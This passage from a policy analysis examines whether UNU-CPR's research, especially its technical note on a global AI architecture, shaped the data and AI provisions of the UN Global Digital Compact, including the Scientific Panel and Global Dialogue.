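Compatible rules can also help small companies that cannot afford lawyers in every country, and states asked the working group to consider how to share the benefits. Whether the text favours large companies depends mostly on the conditions governments attach to data crossing borders, so it is risky to negotiate data flows and benefit-sharing on separate tracks. In *Why a cross-track approach is necessary to steer the work*, Gurumurthy (2026), a civil society member of the group, called for the tracks to be considered together.

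### The Decade as an "input"

UNU-CPR lists the idea of a Decade, put forward in the Breakthrough report and its own briefs, against Objectives 1 to 4 of the Compact. The idea could have had some influence, because the Board proposed it a year before the zero draft, and the three working papers also came before that draft. But UNU-CPR does not identify any submission, delegation or meeting that brought the Decade to the drafters. The list is also too broad, because the first three objectives are mainly about internet access and skills, the digital economy, and rights and safety online, and most of these topics have only a limited connection to a campaign about data.

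Other people were making similar proposals. Passarelli and colleagues reported that the heads of UN agencies had endorsed a paper calling for a process that could lead to a global data compact. They also credited the European Union, the G7 and the G20 with promoting interoperability, so that word's appearance in the title of Objective 4 is poor evidence of Porciuncula's influence. Verhulst (2024) returned to the subject in *Making the Global Digital Compact a reality*, which recommended four steps for carrying out the compact, including data stewards and more systematic sharing. It was published on 5 September 2024, too late to affect the text.

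UNU-CPR would have a better case if it pointed to the core group the Board proposed. Like that group, the CSTD's working group brings together governments and others and may draft principles for data governance. The resemblance does not show where the idea came from, and UNU-CPR's list does not mention it.

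## The proposal for a global architecture for artificial intelligence

The proposal on AI comes from the sixth shift of the Breakthrough report. There the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism wrote that the unregulated growth of transformative AI "poses massive – even existential – risks". Many governments and regional bodies had begun to make rules, but the Board found five faults in these efforts:

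- standards differed seriously between regions
- low- and middle-income countries had little part in them
- the international system was far behind the private sector
- states and armed groups could turn civilian technology to military use
- work on development and climate often ignored what new technologies meant for peace and security

The Board asked the Summit only to agree on a timeline for developing a global architecture for AI, not to create one. Governments, companies and civil society would hold a series of dialogues under the UN, specifically under the proposed Global Commission. A scientific advisory board would report regularly on how the technology was changing. The aim was a shared set of definitions and standards for identifying and reducing global AI risks. The Board also suggested a fund for research on existential risks.

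The Board made two further requests about weapons. Talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, had stalled in the forum that handles them. The Board wanted the Summit to set a deadline for draft rules, after which the General Assembly would take over. It also asked states to consider a global ban on nuclear launches without human control.

### The technical note

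UNU-CPR developed the request for a timeline into a technical note. In July 2023 it held a workshop with more than 30 academics and UN officials, and their discussion informed *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* (Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2023). The people thanked in the paper for taking part and commenting included Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's Technology Envoy, two officials from the Executive Office, and staff of the ITU and the UN human rights office. Several were well placed to carry ideas into the Compact, although the acknowledgement does not mean they agreed with the paper.

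The authors argued that the UN should lead because AI's risks cross borders and no state can regulate them alone. Without a coordinator, they wrote, national and regional rules would overlap and leave gaps. They also thought that ungoverned AI could damage the UN's own work. Their examples included aid agencies that collect biometric data from vulnerable people, and a deadly 2022 attack on UN peacekeepers in the Democratic Republic of Congo that was partly blamed on online disinformation.

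The second example connects the note to a UNU-CPR policy brief on AI-powered disinformation, which came from a project with the peacebuilding organization Interpeace. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues wrote that the project found growing concern about AI-made content and relatively little investment in moderating social media, especially in countries already in crisis. They wanted any new AI initiative to make this a priority. UNU-CPR later listed its disinformation work under a peacebuilding action in the Pact. In the Compact, states call on companies to label or watermark AI-generated material, but they left out the drafts' warning about manipulated information and international peace.

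These arguments show that the UN has a stake in AI and a uniquely broad membership, but not that it could do the job, which depends on its powers and speed. The rest of the note covers both.

### Building blocks from aviation, climate and nuclear energy

Fournier-Tombs and colleagues first sorted the existing norms into three groups, all of which a global architecture would have to cover. Ethical norms came earliest, including UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. Legal norms were rare because only a handful of countries had begun to write laws specific to AI. Technical standards were often more concrete, but they dealt with problems that had technical solutions, such as overly uniform training data.

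The paper examined the components of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the IPCC and the International Atomic Energy Agency to see what such an architecture might contain. It presented these components as options and did not insist on a new organization.

Suppose states had adopted the whole scheme and scientists found that a type of open-source model was making fraud much easier. The scientists would report this in a regular assessment. A technical commission would draft a standard, a governing council of perhaps 35 states would approve it, and regional commissions would help governments apply it. The standard would be based on a framework convention, a treaty that sets out principles and leaves the details to later agreements. An assembly of all member states would elect the council and meet every one to three years.

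The paper left four decisions to policymakers, particularly the AI Advisory Body, which Guterres had announced in August 2023. One was how to keep up with a constantly changing technology. The authors thought a working group could revise detailed standards in short cycles, as in "agile" software development, under a more stable convention. They disagreed with the many people who had concluded that only broad, non-binding rules could keep up. Scientific assessments would have to appear at least once a year, whereas the IPCC's appear every five to seven years.

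Under the proposal, companies and civil society would contribute to meetings but not vote, because companies, unlike governments, do not answer to citizens. Quotas would keep the participants diverse. To make global rules compatible with regional and national ones, the UN's regional commissions could pass standards on to countries in their regions and bring ideas from those countries to the global level.

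The last decision was the scope of the rules. The paper left open which uses of AI should count as high-risk, and noted the criticism that a use may be tolerable for most people but unacceptable for a marginalized group. It also left open whether to include military AI. It raised the possibility of separate but overlapping bodies, and reported that many people thought leaving out arms control would be a mistake.

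### Reporting or enforcement

Ndior (2023), a French law professor who co-wrote the note, responded to it in his own paper, *Addressing the Challenges of Creating a Global AI Architecture*. He expected some resistance from regional organizations. The European Union, the African Union and others were developing rules that reflected their own values and concerns, and he wanted the UN to work with them early to keep the rules from diverging. He also expected some states to object to any mention of human rights, but thought mentioning them was essential. Regional human rights treaties already refer to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so UN practice on AI might influence regional courts.

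Ndior favoured the proposed Global Commission because, as a forum, it would need no founding treaty and could act less formally than an international organization. He wanted it to set standards for governments and companies. He thought an enforcement mechanism was the surest way to regulate AI but also the most likely to keep states from joining. He therefore expected periodic reporting, which human rights treaty bodies already use, to win more support. Reporting can embarrass a government or company that breaks a standard but cannot force it to comply.

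### The AI Advisory Body

Guterres convened the AI Advisory Body for 12 months from 26 October 2023, with 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. He had first proposed it in 2020, before both *Our Common Agenda* and the Board. Gill, who had contributed to UNU-CPR's workshop or its note, was a member.

UNU-CPR states that it gave the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence "critical research support" and contributed to its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). UNU-CPR does not describe the research or say which recommendations drew on it. The report lists United Nations University among possible partners for training states' representatives, but that concerns future work. The support may have been substantial, but the description is too vague to show that any particular idea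 came from UNU-CPR.

The report resembles the technical note in its method. The AI Advisory Body also examined the bodies for climate, aviation and atomic energy, and preferred to identify the functions AI governance needed before choosing a model to copy. These comparisons are obvious, however, and the Advisory Body considered others too, including the European physics laboratory CERN and the institutions that police money laundering.

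Its conclusions were more cautious. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence had a mandate that allowed it to design a new international agency, but it decided not to recommend one for the time being. Nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to verify and enforce, it wrote, and states had little appetite for an expensive new organization. It proposed lighter arrangements:

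- a scientific panel that would report every year and also when new risks emerged
- a policy dialogue twice a year
- an exchange for technical standards
- a network and a fund to help countries build capacity
- a framework for the data used to train AI
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

The AI Advisory Body listed signs that states might need a stronger institution after all, including the development of uncontrollable AI, the use of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and indications of superintelligence. It acknowledged that a response might come too late if states waited for a threat to appear, and hoped that continued scientific assessments would give them warning.

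It also identified weaknesses in two of the models that UNU-CPR had used. Nuclear inspectors deal with specific materials that states largely control, whereas the most powerful AI is spread across industry and governments. Civil aviation is easy to separate from military aviation, but general-purpose AI has both civil and military uses. These differences weaken the case for copying a nuclear or aviation regulator, but they matter much less for scientific assessments, since researchers can study a technology without controlling it.

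### Objective 5 through the drafts

The Compact deals with AI mainly in Objective 5. In the zero draft of April 2024, the United Nations co-facilitators proposed a scientific panel and an annual dialogue. The panel would report every six months and give early warning where necessary. The dialogue would include experts from companies, universities, civil society and government AI safety institutes. The co-facilitators also wanted a fund to pay for data, computing power and training, with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025.

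In the first revision, the United Nations co-facilitators extended the panel to all emerging technologies but removed the six-month interval and the early warnings. They kept the fund but replaced the dialogue with a contact group of government experts, with other groups only in a supporting role. By September, states had limited the panel to AI again and reopened the dialogue to everyone, but had dropped the fund. Instead, they asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options that took account of the AI Advisory Body's proposal for a fund.

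States also made the objective less ambitious. The UN's role was "central" in April, "vital" in May and "important" in September, although by then it included "shaping" AI governance as well as supporting it. The panel was to promote scientific "understanding" rather than the "consensus" mentioned in the zero draft. States would share best practices instead of harmonizing safety standards.

The text the United Nations adopted contains some of the technical note's building blocks but omits those that would have given a new body authority over states.

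| Building block in the technical note | Nearest provision in the adopted Compact |
|---|---|
| Regular scientific assessments | The Scientific Panel, with no set interval for its reports |
| Capacity development | Training partnerships and a request for financing options |
| Standards and protocols | A call for standards organizations to work together |
| Invited organizations | The Global Dialogue, open to "all relevant stakeholders" |
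| Coordination between sectors | A UN office for digital cooperation in general |
| Regional commissions | A role in digital transformation, not specific to AI |
| Human rights mechanism, possibly with complaints | Commitments to human rights law, but no complaints mechanism for AI |
| Framework convention | None |
| Technical commission, governing council and assembly | None |

States did not agree on the timeline the Board had requested for a global architecture, but they went further than its request in one respect by committing to create two specific bodies. The research fund on existential risks that the Board had requested had no counterpart even in the zero draft, whose fund was for development. In the adopted text, states recognize "new risks for humanity" but do not mention existential ones.

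The two requests on weapons had no chance of adoption once states had confined the whole Compact to "the non-military domain". States added that limit after the first revision, which did not contain it. In the zero draft, the word "non-military" applied only to the safety standards that the dialogue would promote. Other parts of the Pact deal with military AI, but the separation is awkward because hospitals and armies can use the same general-purpose model. A panel that studies only the model's civilian risks will still produce findings relevant to military use.

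### Where the Scientific Panel came from

The best evidence about the origin of the Scientific Panel comes from a discussion with the co-facilitators just before the Summit. UNU-CPR hosted it with the Carnegie Council, a New York non-profit that works on ethics in international affairs. It took place on the day the AI Advisory Body launched its final report, which was 19 September 2024 according to *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, a news item from IISD, a Canadian research institute. Fournier-Tombs, the lead author of the technical note, moderated, and the panellists also included Vilas Dhar, a member of the AI Advisory Body.

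Anna Karin Eneström, the Swedish co-facilitator, congratulated Dhar on the report. She said the proposal for the Scientific Panel, which states had not yet agreed to, built "very much on your work", and that the co-facilitators had been in contact with the AI Advisory Body throughout the process. Chola Milambo, her Zambian colleague, also traced the panel and a global forum to the Advisory Body's recommendations.

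An audience member asked what had been lost in the negotiations. Milambo regretted the loss of a dashboard for tracking progress against the Compact's targets, and Eneström regretted the loss of some measurable commitments. Dhar, speaking outside his UN role, thought people should ask why some ideas had been left out.

The Scientific Panel passes the first of the three checks for UNU-CPR's influence, the one on dates, because the Board had suggested regular scientific reports on AI a year before the zero draft, and the technical note appeared about seven months before the draft.

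The evidence for the second check, a documented route, is incomplete. Eneström, a co-facilitator, acknowledged the AI Advisory Body but not UNU-CPR. UNU-CPR could have influenced the co-facilitators indirectly, through its research support or through Gill. But it claims to have contributed to the Advisory Body's final report, which came out five months after the co-facilitators had put the panel into the zero draft. They more likely drew on the Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023 or on conversations with its members, and UNU-CPR would need to show that it had influenced those.

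The proposal fails the third check because other people had already suggested it. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues wrote that companies and academics had recently published many ideas for governing AI, including assessments modelled on the IPCC's. The IPCC model was familiar to anyone who worked at the UN. UNU-CPR probably helped make the idea more familiar, but a scientific panel on AI would have been an obvious candidate for the Compact even without the technical note.

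### Disagreement over the UN's role

The strongest evidence for a UN forum is that many countries are missing from the others. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, among them the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the declaration from the first AI safety summit. Seven countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, had joined all seven initiatives, while 118, mostly in the global South, had joined none. Those 118 countries use AI that others build and govern, and the UN is the only forum where they are all already members.

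This argument supports a discussion at the UN more than it supports a new UN regulator. Several agencies already work on AI. At the Carnegie Council event, the head of the ITU, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, warned against reinventing what exists and pointed to the group of UN agencies that the ITU leads with UNESCO. She had an institutional interest in saying so, but many delegations had also wanted to avoid duplication. But specialized agencies deal only with the aspects of AI that fall within their mandates. The AI Advisory Body accepted that many institutions would share the work and proposed that the UN connect them.

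The Compact left the design of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to later negotiations. In August 2025 the General Assembly settled their terms in resolution 79/325, which provides for a Panel of 40 experts serving in a personal capacity and schedules the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 over the objections of the United States, which does not think the UN should govern AI. The Panel can work without American support, but many of the companies whose systems it has to assess are American.
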